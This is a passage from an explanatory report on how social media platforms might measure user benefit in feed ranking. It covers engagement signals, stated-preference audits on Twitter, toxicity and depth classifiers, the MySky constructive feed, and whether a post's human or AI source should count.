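The model also needs a diagram of which things influence which. V influences nearly every behaviour. Clicking or opening a notification makes a reply possible, and it also makes a press of "See less often" more likely, because people often look at something before deciding they dislike it. The anchor must meet three further conditions:

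1. It carries information about value whatever else the user did.
2. It influences no other behaviour in the model, which is reasonable if pressing the button is usually the last thing a user does.
3. Once a user has pressed it, the way they reached it reveals nothing more about value.

The anchor can be used to estimate how often users value the notifications they reply to. With invented numbers, suppose users press "See less often" on 2% of the notifications they click but do not value, and on only 0.2% of those they click and reply to. Because every press must come from a notification the user did not value, users did not value 0.2 ÷ 2, or 10%, of the notifications they clicked and replied to, and valued the other 90%.

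Nobody can observe which notifications users value, so Milli and colleagues estimated the equivalent of the 2% by comparing notifications chosen by an algorithm with others sent at random. They assumed that users valued half of the first group and none of the second. Their model also started from an even chance that a user valued any given notification. The exact results depend on these assumptions, so the order of the behaviours is more reliable than the probabilities.

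| What the user did | Estimated probability that they valued it |
| --- | --- |
| Turned off notifications | 0 |
| Clicked | 0.65 |
| Watched the video | 0.77 |
| Followed a link | 0.84 |
| Replied | 0.93 |
| Liked | 0.95 |
| Retweeted | 0.96 |
| Lingered for more than 20 seconds | 0.99 |
| Retweeted with a comment | 1.00 |

The results depended a lot on the diagram. A simpler version treated all the behaviours as independent once value was known, and nearly all its probabilities were negative. Another left out the influence of clicking and opening on "See less often", and most behaviours then counted as evidence that the user did not value the notification. The full model could also capture combinations of behaviours that a weighted sum would miss. A long time in the app was strong evidence of value if the notification had brought the user there (0.91), but not if the user was already in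 the app (0.64).

The high figure for replies depends on the questionable assumption that someone who clicked on a worthless notification is just as likely to press "See less often" whether or not they replied. A user who replies in anger may be enjoying the fight and not want to see fewer such posts. The model would wrongly count that reply as a sign of value, along with retweets meant to mock a post. The anchor is also doubtful because a user can value a notification and still press "See less often" to get fewer like it.

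A like would be a worse anchor, because people like tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation politely. The paper sets out five kinds of evidence that could show whether a measure is valid, and concentrates on one, whether the relationships inside the model look sensible. Comparing the model's estimates with survey answers would be a stronger test. The data covered three days of notifications to millions of users, and the home feed may work differently.

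### What Twitter users said they wanted

Smitha Milli, who led that work, later took part in an audit that asked people about their own feeds. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm picked for each user, and the researchers also gathered the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from. They could take part up to four times, and they completed 1,730 surveys in total. The researchers had published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance.

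The table shows the difference between the algorithm's picks and the chronological feed, in standard deviations. A positive number means the measured quantity was higher in the algorithm's picks.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 | No clear difference |
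| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The algorithm's picks were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations each. They left readers feeling worse about the other side (−0.17) and slightly better about their own (+0.08).

Some of these differences are small in everyday terms. An earlier version of the paper with the same title (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) gives the underlying averages. On a scale that starts at 0 for "not at all angry", the average score for the author's anger rose from 0.35 in the chronological feed to 0.55 in the algorithm's picks. Users were also asked whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. With "yes" scored as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, the average for political tweets fell from 0.52 to 0.47. In both feeds, users wanted more of the political tweets than they rejected. The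 algorithm was somewhat worse at choosing political tweets that users wanted, but very slightly better at choosing tweets in general.

The researchers then built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets the user most wanted, out of the roughly twenty they had rated. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the algorithm's picks, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but almost all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds, and users' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly from those under Twitter's algorithm.

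Ranking by what people say they want could therefore make a feed calmer but expose people to fewer opposing views, though this trade-off may be avoidable. Users had only three possible answers, so many tweets tied, and the researchers had broken ties at random. When they broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without giving readers more tweets from their own side. The pool of tweets was also small, and half of it had been picked for engagement, so it may have contained few polite tweets from political opponents. On Facebook, by contrast, other researchers found that ranking by stated preferences reduced the share of posts from people's own racial or religious group. Perhaps people favour their own political side even after reflection, and not only on impulse.

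The third feed used people's actual answers, but a platform would have to predict them, so the improvement on a real platform would probably be smaller. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole. They also rated every tweet they were shown, including many they would normally have scrolled past.

### Quality, surveys and retention

Cunningham and colleagues collected evidence that giving weight to things other than engagement often makes users more likely to stay if the platform waits long enough, though platforms might worry that it would drive them away. Much of this evidence concerns quality scores, which rate a post the same way for everyone, for example by how informative it is or whether it is clickbait.

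Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month, those users were more active on most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. YouTube saw a similar pattern when it demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and passed that of a comparison group.

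The evidence on surveys is thinner. Multiple platforms had at least one model predicting survey answers that correlated with long-term retention, but other survey models did not, and in 2024 the review identified no clear public evidence. The two Meta studies have since provided some, but the only test with a published length lasted 14 days. Five of the seven platforms represented at the workshop already used predicted survey answers in ranking, but this probably overstates how common the practice is, since the workshop was about signals other than engagement. A later commentary by the Knight-Georgetown Institute found that using surveys to recommend content was "far from pervasive".

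Predicted survey answers can also help improve the quality of a feed. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted "worth your time" answers to rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. This is encouraging because users often can't tell whether a post is accurate, but one short test on one platform can't establish how far their judgement can be relied on.

### Which evidence should count most

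The Knight-Georgetown Institute ranks the evidence a platform might use. It puts users' own settings and controls first, as the most robust approach where they exist. Without them, a platform could look at which accounts people follow. Surveys can represent all users but reach few of them. If a user has neither stated preferences nor answered a survey, a platform can predict their answers from other people's, or ask a small group to deliberate at length and apply its conclusions to everyone. Engagement ranks last and is not sufficient by itself. The institute's paper does not specify whether follows should outrank surveys.

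For people who use them, controls should take priority over other signals. Someone who has blocked dieting videos has shown what she wants more clearly than any prediction could. But most platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that only a few per cent of users use any control besides following. Better prompts raised this as much as tenfold on one platform, and newer controls that accept requests in plain language may also help. Defaults have a large effect too. An internal Meta document from 2021 reported that 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the option on, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default. A setting that a user has never changed is therefore poor evidence of what she wants. Some people also use controls strategically, reporting posts to suppress opinions they dislike.

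Rare signals can still be useful in ranking. Facebook found that people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. But when it trained a model on signals such as closing a post and added the predictions to its ranking, "worth your time" answers improved by 3.3%, and inflammatory viral content fell by 8–10%. However, a random survey is better than counting button presses for finding out how well a feed serves all its users, because the people who look for buttons are unusual.

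A study of X supports placing follows above what the algorithm infers from engagement. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked the 715 American X users mentioned earlier about their personal values, such as tradition and caring for others, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. Users' values had an average correlation of 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, and −0.15 with those the algorithm amplified. The gap was wider for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive. Follows partly depend on the algorithm, though, because people tend to follow accounts it has already shown them.

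Some results from the same study don't fit the low ranking of engagement. The posts people liked matched their values nearly as well as the accounts they followed did, with correlations of 0.25 for Democrats and 0.22 for Republicans. Reposts matched at least as well on average, at 0.41 and 0.28. Correlations for replies were near zero, at −0.07 and 0.06, which fits the idea that people often reply to argue.

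That is hard to reconcile with the Georgetown group's main report, *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), which lists writing a long comment, along with answering a survey or making a purchase, as a stronger sign of what users want than a like. Effort may be a good sign of intent, but people also put effort into quarrels. However, the evidence against replies is limited. Epstein and colleagues recorded 961 actions by 149 people, only about 65 of them replies, and did not separate long replies from short ones. They also made their comparison with people's general values, and a user can be glad to have argued with a post that offends them.

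Most users will never answer a survey or change a setting, so nearly every benefit score will be a prediction, with many of its inputs drawn from behaviour. Predictions therefore matter more in practice than their place in the order suggests. The Knight-Georgetown Institute accepts them if they rest on wishes explicitly expressed by users or a representative sample of users. The Reels model comes close to meeting this condition, to the extent that its weighting makes the sample representative. A formula fails the condition if it gives a comment five times the weight of a like because an employee chose those numbers.

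## Measuring benefit from the post itself

A platform has no clicks or survey answers for a new post, and viewers can't judge everything that matters about it, such as whether the exercise in post A is safe. The platform can instead score the post's words, sounds and images before anyone has seen it.

### How software scores a post

Many scores come from a classifier, a program that estimates whether an item belongs to a category. Building one takes four steps.

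1. Researchers define the quality they want to measure, such as "asks a question in order to understand someone better".
2. People read example posts and label the ones that fit the definition. Several people label each post, so that researchers can see how often they agree.
3. The classifier learns from most of the labelled posts. Researchers hold back the rest and compare the classifier's verdicts on them with the labels people gave.
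4. If the two match closely enough, the platform runs the classifier on every new post. It usually produces a number between 0 and 1.

Developers who use a large language model can skip most of the third step. They put the definition in the model's instructions and ask for a score, so they need human labels only to check the results. They can also rewrite the definition in an afternoon, but scores from before and after the change are then hard to compare.

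These scores are easy to misread. Perspective, the best-known service of this kind, rates how "toxic" a comment is. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) that Jigsaw scaled the scores to a collection of comments in which half were toxic. Suppose that nine in ten comments with a score of 0.9 in such a collection are toxic, which is odds of 9 to 1. On a forum where only 2% of comments are toxic, the odds for the same score fall to 9 to 49, or a probability of about 16%. This does little harm if a platform only sorts comments by score, because their order stays the same, but it matters a lot if the platform demotes everything above 0.9.

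### What agreement between raters shows

Researchers often measure agreement with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For qualities like compassion, alpha is often low. *Annotator in the Loop* (Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues, 2024) first tested its definitions on online crowd workers, and alpha ranged from 0.09 to 0.25. Clearer definitions raised the range to 0.12–0.43.

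They then hired seven raters in the United States for ten weeks. The raters trained in groups, helped revise the definitions, and met weekly to discuss difficult cases. They labelled 11,973 comments from news sites for six qualities. Alpha was 0.63 for curiosity and 0.44 for constructiveness, compared with 0.19 and 0.31 in an older dataset whose raters had worked alone.

High agreement between raters shows that a definition is clear enough to apply consistently. Without that consistency, a classifier has little to learn from. But agreement doesn't show that posts that fit the definition benefit users. Discussion can also raise agreement by leading raters to an interpretation that outsiders wouldn't share. In this case, none of the raters placed themselves at or to the right of the political centre.

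Hartmann and colleagues explain that a close match between a classifier and human labels shows that the classifier has reproduced the labelling scheme, but the scheme may not have captured the right thing. To find out whether the labelled quality benefits people, researchers need evidence about those people, such as survey answers or experimental results.

### Communicative quality

Perspective first scored toxicity, but Jigsaw later added scores for qualities a platform might want more of, which it calls bridging attributes. Bridging means favouring posts that opposing groups both rate well, or that have qualities thought to help them understand each other. The definitions below come from *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025) and from Schmer-Galunder and colleagues, several of whom worked at Jigsaw. The last two rows are negative counterparts.

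| Attribute | What the comment does |
| --- | --- |
| Affinity | Mentions interests, motives or outlooks the author shares with others |
| Compassion | Shows concern or support for other people's feelings |
| Curiosity | Asks questions to understand a person or idea better |
| Nuance | Brings in several points of view, or adds useful detail |
| Personal story | Supports a claim with the author's own experience |
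| Reasoning | Makes specific or well-argued points |
| Respect | Is courteous towards beliefs the author doesn't hold |
| Alienation | Treats opponents as inferior, less than human or outside society's norms |
| Moral outrage | Directs anger or disgust at people who break ethical standards |

These attributes suit conversations between people who disagree but are a poor guide to most other posts. A physiotherapist calmly demonstrating an exercise shows little curiosity or compassion, while someone who says a miracle cure fixed their back is telling a personal story, so the useless miracle-cure post could easily score higher than the physiotherapist's. Post B would probably score badly for moral outrage even if everything in it were true, including that the local hospital was about to close.

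Toxicity, the most heavily used of Jigsaw's scores, shows how a definition can go wrong. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. But an experiment cited by Hartmann and colleagues found that people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds, so toxicity seems to keep some readers there. The instructions to raters also differed from the published definition, because a comment could count as toxic for either being rude or driving people away.

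The scores fit other concepts still less well. When researchers compared Perspective's scores for tweets by members of Congress with human judgements of political incivility, the best F1 they could get was 0.33. (F1 combines the share of flagged tweets that were really uncivil with the share of uncivil tweets that were flagged. A perfect classifier gets 1.)

Perspective is still running in early December 2026. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will stay active until 31 December, and Jigsaw will not help users move to a replacement. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access in February.

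Jigsaw retrained Perspective while it was in service, without publishing version numbers. When researchers rescored a standard set of text snippets with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which roughly halved the number rated toxic. A feed that depended on Perspective could therefore have started ranking posts differently without its developers changing anything. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million snippets, so developers will at least be able to compare a replacement with the original.

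### Depth

Scores can also measure how much a post explains. In August 2026, Deng, Jiang and colleagues published depth scores for about 150,000 short videos, on a seven-level scale, in *Content Depth Matters in Short-Video Recommendation*. They define depth as how far a video develops a topic from isolated information into structured understanding, for example by explaining a concept, demonstrating a procedure or analysing how something works. The examples about back pain are invented.

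| Level | What the video does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Entertains or creates a mood | A comedian puts his back out lifting a cat |
| 1 | States a point without explaining it | "Sitting is bad for you" |
| 2 | Explains a single idea | What a slipped disc is |
| 3 | Shows how to do something | An exercise, step by step |
| 4 | Explains causes or mechanisms | Why the exercise relieves pressure on a nerve |
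| 5 | Weighs evidence, including its limits | Trials of exercise compared with trials of painkillers |
| 6 | Builds a general principle | A rule for deciding when any new pain needs a doctor |

A language model assigned the scores by reading each video's caption, category label and speech transcript, without seeing the video. To choose the model, the researchers had five people from computer science and psychology score a smaller set of videos, then tested six leading models against the median of their scores. The best, Qwen3.7-Max, gave exactly the same score as the human median 78% of the time.

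Most of the 150,000 videos either scored low or could not be scored. The researchers then trained 13 recommender systems on the viewing histories of 10,000 users and averaged the depth of the videos each system recommended. On a scale where 100 means every recommended video is level 6, random choice scored 6.59 and the 13 systems scored between 6.70 and 7.59. In a smaller sample, random choice scored 6.90 and the systems scored between 6.22 and 8.12. All of these scores equal less than half a level.

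In the full dataset, every system chose slightly deeper videos than chance would, which doesn't support the paper's conclusion that recommenders consistently prefer shallow videos. A better reading is that depth had almost no effect on what the systems chose, and the available videos were mostly shallow. Engagement ranking may be part of the reason, since users had already come across these videos on a commercial platform. The 13 systems were research models, so a platform's own feed could behave differently.

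The study counted any video without a usable transcript as 0, which makes its averages less informative. For example, a silent demonstration of a back exercise counted the same as the comedian with the cat. Deng and colleagues therefore describe the averages as lower bounds.

Depth fits best as a measure of benefit when benefit is defined by a list of objective goods that includes knowledge. Even then, it measures only an opportunity to learn, because the study did not test whether viewers understood or remembered anything. The scale also does not require a video to be true. Posts A and C would both reach level 3 if each had a clear spoken explanation, even if nobody could cook the dish in post C. A fluent but false explanation of how a useless supplement "resets" the spine could reach level 4.

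### Constructiveness on MySky

MySky is an optional feed on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders supply their own ranking algorithms. Jonathan Stray and Renée DiResta, researchers at Berkeley and Georgetown, built it with colleagues as a working example of a feed designed for more than engagement. Stray's *MySky*, written in September 2026 for the developers of AT Protocol, Bluesky's underlying technology, describes how the feed works.

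MySky first gathers candidate posts. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) reproduces a settings panel in which 30% of these posts come from accounts the user follows, 20% from posts those accounts liked, 25% from authors and topics the user has liked, and 25% from posts popular across the network. Users can change each share and can limit the feed to the last few hours or extend it to a week.

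Each candidate post then gets one score for the predicted chance that the user will like, share or comment on it, and a second for its estimated constructiveness. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (2026) lists reasoning, personal experience, curiosity, compassion and respect among the qualities that raise the second score, and generalisation, scapegoating, moral outrage and toxicity among those that lower it. An angry post can still count as constructive if it helps people relate to each other across a disagreement.

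By default, the ranking formula gives the two equal weight:

score = 0.5 × engagement + 0.5 × constructiveness

Users can adjust either weight with a slider. Finally, MySky ranks posts lower if they repeat an author or topic, so that one news story doesn't fill the feed. Another panel shows how each component affected a post's position.

Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. If engagement predictions ranged only from 0.01 to 0.10 while constructiveness scores ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, constructiveness would determine nearly every comparison, unless the system first put both on a common scale. A user who sets the sliders to the middle may therefore get a less balanced feed than the settings imply.

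By September 2026, more than 60,000 people were using MySky each day. Bskycheck's *Bluesky in numbers* (2026) counted 1.1 million active accounts on Bluesky on 24 October, so MySky reaches perhaps one in twenty, depending on how each counts activity. That is a lot for an optional feed from an outside project, and it shows that some people will choose such a feed. But these people may be unusual, and their choice does not establish that the feed is good for them. To find out whether it is, researchers have to compare people with and without this kind of ranking, as the Prosocial Ranking Challenge did on Facebook, X and Reddit.

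MySky's constructiveness score builds on Perspective's classifiers, so if the score still relies on the live Perspective service, MySky will need to replace that service by January. The project already plans to add a language model that scores posts against a user's description of the feed they want.

### Creators who write to the score

Goodhart's law applies to these scores as much as to engagement. A creator could raise the score of an attack on a politician by opening with "I'm genuinely curious" and a personal story. They could also use a language model to rewrite a script in seconds so that it sounds reasoned and respectful.

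In the depth study's tests, crude tricks mostly failed to change a video's score. Adding about 50% more meaningless words to the transcripts changed the score of only 2% of low-scoring videos and 5% of medium-scoring ones. Giving entertainment videos the category label of a more serious subject changed none of their scores. But none of these tests involved imitating an explanation, which a creator who wants a higher score would do.

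Open code makes this harder to prevent because creators can read it too. In *MySky is an Open Reference Implementation for Good Social Media Algorithms*, Stray (2026) invites other developers to copy the code, and users benefit from being able to check how their feed works. MySky has 60,000 daily users, so creators have little reason yet to tailor their posts to its formula, but they would have more reason to if a large platform adopted it.

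A platform may also fail to notice the problem if it judges its feed by the same score it uses to rank posts. AI developers made a similar mistake with Perspective, using it both to filter the training text for language models and to evaluate the finished models. A model that had learned Perspective's errors could still score well. Similarly, a feed ranked by constructiveness will contain posts with high constructiveness scores whether or not the conversation has improved. Having people label a fresh sample of the top-ranked posts would be a better check.

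### Dialect, language and culture

Jigsaw's early toxicity model gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* recounts that the model had performed well on test data and that Jigsaw had audited its raters' labels for accuracy. The labelling was careful, but a second audit found that most of the training comments that mentioned race, religion or gender had been labelled toxic. The model could therefore learn to treat the mention of an identity as a sign of toxicity, even if every label was correct.

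Later studies found that Perspective made similar errors on other groups' speech. It too often flagged African-American English, posts by LGBTQ+ people, and slurs that the targeted group had reclaimed, while it missed much of the hatred directed at marginalised groups. One abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, and the same insult in English scored 0.97. A feed that demoted posts Perspective scored as toxic would have hidden some people's ordinary conversation and let through abuse of others. Hartmann and colleagues reasonably caution that Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it, and that closed competitors may be no better.

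Some of the disagreement among raters is real, and better training data would not remove it. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports a survey of 17,280 people in which young adults, LGBTQ+ people and those who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic. Tuning the classifier to individuals improved its accuracy by 86% on average. Raters in the bridging study also had trouble with unfamiliar settings, and one said some comments were hard to label without knowing Canadian politics or Catholic teaching. What bridges a divide also varies by place, and Tech and Social Cohesion notes that Philadelphia, Lagos and Karachi have different divisions.

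Language models make it easier to write a separate definition for each community, but someone still has to write each one. A model that follows a definition well in English may follow it badly in Hindi, so developers need to check each language separately.

### Posts whose worth depends on context

Words that would insult a stranger can be a joke between friends. Perspective scored each comment without the conversation around it, and it sometimes labelled replies as hateful when they argued against hatred. It also scored only the first 501 characters, so if an author quoted a long insult and then rebutted it, the score could depend only on the insult. Developers can fix some of these errors by giving the scorer the whole post and the messages before it.

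Post A is a harder case because the relevant context is the viewer's physical condition. The exercise may relieve our user's sore back, but it could injure someone with a recent spinal fracture. Any score based only on the video must be the same for both people, even with more raters or a better language model.

A scorer could still check for things that matter to every viewer, such as whether the presenter explains who should avoid the exercise and when to stop, and whether the instructions agree with clinical guidance. A careful version of post A would then rank above a reckless one, which would make injuries less likely. None of the scores described above checks these things directly.

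To go further, the platform would need to know about the fracture. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that future scorers consider who is speaking and to whom, but they acknowledge that this means holding more personal data. For post A, that data would be a medical record, and many people would reasonably prefer to read the warning and decide for themselves.

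## Whether the source of a post should count

The video in post A can't show whether the person demonstrating the exercise is a physiotherapist. The platform may know more, such as how long the account has existed, whether anyone has checked the owner's qualifications, and whether the same footage has appeared elsewhere. It has to decide whether any of this should change the post's benefit score.

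### Four kinds of authenticity

When people call a source authentic, they may mean any of four things. Post A could fail on each of them.

| Sense | Question | How post A could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | Is the account who it says it is? | The "physiotherapist" is an actor with no training |
| Human authorship | Did a person make the work? | A video generator produced the demonstration |
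| Originality | Is the work new rather than copied? | The account took the video from a real clinic's page |
| Reliability | Does the publisher have a good record? | The account's earlier videos promoted a useless supplement |

A post can fail on one criterion and pass on the rest. A real clinic may publish an AI-generated demonstration and label it as such. A stolen video may show an excellent exercise, and a doctor who posts under their own name may regularly be wrong.

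Several failures can also occur together. The Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, concluded that Meta should have put a "High Risk AI" label on a misleading AI-generated war video. The label would have shown that AI made the video, but not who ran the page that posted it. Signs of deception also led the Board to ask who was behind the page. Meta then disabled three linked accounts for inauthenticity and engagement abuse.

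Platforms sometimes use the word in other senses. From July 2025, YouTube's rules on earning money used "inauthentic content" to mean mass-produced or repetitive videos, which a person can make by hand under their own name. Separate rules covered copied material and creators who misrepresent themselves. Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026) reports that the company renamed the category "generic or repetitive content" in July 2026.

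### Source as evidence

One reason to count the source is that it can be evidence about things the post doesn't show. Suppose post B reports that officials will vote on Thursday to close the local hospital. Before looking at the clip, the platform considers the report as likely to be accurate as not, which is odds of 1 to 1. The clip shows an agenda for the meeting, and such evidence is three times as common in accurate reports as in inaccurate ones. The platform also gives each source a factor, which is 4 for a reliable outlet and 0.5 for an unknown one. (All these numbers are invented.) The odds multiply:

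final odds = prior odds × content factor × source factor

| Source | Final odds | Probability that the report is accurate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliable outlet | 1 × 3 × 4 = 12 to 1 | 92% |
| Source ignored | 1 × 3 = 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Unknown outlet | 1 × 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 to 1 | 60% |

The same clip deserves more confidence when it comes from some outlets than from others, but a scorer that sees only the clip has to give it the same score whichever outlet posted it.

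The source factor could come from a rating of the outlet's past reports. If raters check a random sample of 100 and find 80 accurate, the odds for that outlet are 4 to 1. Dividing by the odds for reports in general, which are 1 to 1 here, gives a factor of 4. An outlet that gets one report in three right has a factor of 0.5. Raters could instead look at an outlet's practices, such as whether it corrects mistakes and names its owners. This takes less work than checking every claim but gives less direct evidence of accuracy. Ratings can also determine which posts enter a feed, as in a trial that added posts from vetted news outlets.

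A source's rating is useful only to the extent that it applies to the report being judged. A newspaper that is excellent on football may be careless about hospital finances, and an average over all its stories would hide the difference.

Multiplying the two factors also assumes that they are independent once we know whether the report is accurate. Among accurate reports, and separately among inaccurate ones, those from reliable outlets must be no more likely than others to show an agenda. This is often false, because reliable outlets routinely show documents. In the extreme case, the agenda shows only that the clip came from a professional newsroom, which the platform already knew. The content factor then adds no information, so the right answer is 80%, not 92%. A platform can reduce this double counting by training one model on checked reports, with both kinds of evidence as inputs.

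Human authorship can also be evidence that a recipe works. A cook who films a finished dish has made it at least once, while a video generator can show a dish that nobody could cook. Post C's AI origin is therefore a reason to doubt its recipe. But if a hundred users have tried the recipe and liked the result, the platform no longer needs to know who or what made the pictures.

Identity matters most where viewers rely on expertise they can't check. Net Influencer mentions a New York Times investigation that found hundreds of AI-generated doctors, healers and wellness figures promoting supplements or making health claims. A viewer who mistakes one of them for a real doctor gives the advice extra weight because of medical training that the figure doesn't have.

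### Source as part of the value

Sometimes the source of a post matters even when it adds no information about accuracy or usefulness. "We've had a baby girl" is wonderful news from a close friend and of little interest from a stranger, though both may be telling the truth. Readers learn what somebody went through from a nurse's account of a night shift at the threatened hospital. If a language model invented the nurse, they have not learned about anyone's experience, however realistic the details.

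This argument is separate from the one about evidence because it would apply even if the platform already knew whether a post was accurate and whether its advice worked. Most users would then not care where a recipe came from, but they would still care whether a baby in a post was their friend's.

An apology is a less clear case, because its value depends on what it reveals about the person apologising. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) tested this with imagined messages that either apologised or blamed someone. Participants, some of whom saw a label indicating AI assistance, estimated how likely the message was to come from a warm or a cold person. They treated labelled messages as weaker evidence of the sender's character. The recipient of a labelled message has less reason to think the sender chose the words, though they may be just as kind.

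Whether the source of a post can be part of its benefit depends on the theory of well-being. A desire theorist would object to a fake message from a friend even if the reader never discovered it was fake, while a hedonist would not, as with the experience machine. Companies also sometimes treat a human source as valuable in itself. Snap's *Rewarding Authentic Creativity on Spotlight* (2026) cites the "enduring value" of original perspectives and personal storytelling as a reason to favour videos by people.

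This argument supports a narrower rule than Snap's. Personal news is special to the person's friends, and a first-hand account depends on somebody having been there. The value of a diagram of a slipped disc doesn't depend on its author in either way. A ranking formula could therefore count human authorship for personal stories and eyewitness reports without penalising every AI-generated diagram.

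### Rewarding the work behind a post

Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, gives a reason to count a post's source that concerns future posts. Good work often takes years of learning. If a platform pays the same for a skilled video and a low-effort imitation, the skilled creator may stop making videos.

Some invented numbers show how this works. A skilled creator's video is worth 10 to its audience and costs 6 to make. An imitation is worth 4 and costs almost nothing. The platform can't distinguish them, so it pays every creator the average value:

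average reward = (share of skilled videos × 10) + (share of imitations × 4)

When half of the videos are skilled, the reward is 7 and skilled creators make a profit of 1. If more imitations reduce the skilled share to 20%, the reward falls to 5.2, which is less than the 6 a skilled video costs. Some skilled creators then leave, which lowers the average further and causes more of them to leave.

The platform could pay someone to inspect each video. In Cao's model, this is worthwhile if the reliability of the inspection multiplied by the difference in value between the two kinds of video is at least the cost. With a reliability of 0.5 and a difference of 6, an inspection is worth 3, so a cost of 2 is acceptable. If better video generators reduce the reliability to 0.2, an inspection is worth only 1.2 and the platform stops inspecting.

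The argument holds only if videos differ in value in a way the platform can't detect. If later surveys reveal which recipes worked, the platform can reward those recipes without considering who made them. If the videos don't differ in value, skilled creators still lose income, but viewers don't get worse videos, at least until society needs skills that nobody has learned. Cao's most striking evidence also comes from outside social media. For example, papers reporting simple associations from one American health database increased about 47-fold around the time language models became widely available. Feeds plausibly have the same problem, but the model doesn't show how many creators have left or what users lost as a result.

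### Reasons to ignore the source

If the exercise in post A eases our user's back pain, it works whether a physiotherapist, a student or a piece of software made the video. A platform that knows the exercise is safe and effective has no reason to rank the student's version lower. This is a good argument against using the source as evidence once better evidence is available. The argument is weaker for a new post that nobody has checked, and it doesn't apply to posts whose value depends partly on who made them.

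Much of the harm from source ratings falls on newcomers. In the hospital example, an unknown outlet would need content evidence of 24 to 1 to reach the 92% that the reliable outlet reached with 3 to 1. Low scores also bring an outlet fewer readers, and so fewer chances to build a record. The factor of 0.5 is the same for honest beginners and throwaway accounts because it is an average over both. A platform could still show some posts from new outlets and check them, so that each outlet soon had its own factor.

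Identity checks would separate some beginners from impostors, but they could also silence people who have good reasons to stay anonymous. A nurse who knows that the hospital is about to close may be willing to warn people only under a false name. The account would fail an identity check, even though the warning may be the most useful post in the feed.

Platforms also often fail to label AI-generated content. Some AI tools attach provenance to their output, which is a record of how, when and by whom it was made or altered. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites an audit in which auditors uploaded material with standard signals of AI origin to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labelled only 61% of the uploads and commonly stripped out the signals. Only 33% of deepfakes that experts had identified in sensitive contexts had a platform's label. A screenshot can also separate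 a picture from its record. The lack of a label is therefore weak evidence that a person made something, and even a complete record doesn't establish that the content is true.

Platforms can also label posts that don't warrant it. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) describes a study of COVID-19 warnings on TikTok in which 37.3% of the videos examined were benign but had a warning, while 7.7% were harmful or misleading and had none. The warnings were about COVID-19 rather than AI, so these figures don't measure the accuracy of AI detectors, but they show that a platform could demote many harmless posts if it relied on a poor label.

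### What changes when people think AI made something

People might benefit less from AI-generated posts, or they might only react badly to being told that a post is AI-generated. To separate these explanations, an experiment has to vary the label and the actual source independently.

Many experiments vary only the label. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) showed text to a probability sample of British adults, half of whom saw it with an AI label. Those who saw the label thought the text less accurate, but the label had limited other effects. Both groups saw the same text, so the label must have caused the difference. LeeYouk also describes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, in which people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less, even when disclosure was compulsory.

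Labelling AI images can mislead readers about posts that have no label. In a study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, which LeeYouk reviews, labels made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI images. But participants also became more receptive to false claims with human-made images and more sceptical of true claims with labelled AI images. They were treating the image's origin as evidence about the claim, even though false claims can appear with genuine photographs.

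*Label Over Logic?* (2026), a study of how source labels affect people's judgements of faulty reasoning, asked participants which sources they preferred for comments. They ranked humans first, then two forms of human-AI collaboration, then AI alone, and undisclosed sources last. So people may prefer an honest AI label to no label, even though the AI label somewhat reduces their trust in the author. Participants also guessed at sources themselves. Some suspected AI when a comment was too polished, and others took typos or emotional language as signs of a human.

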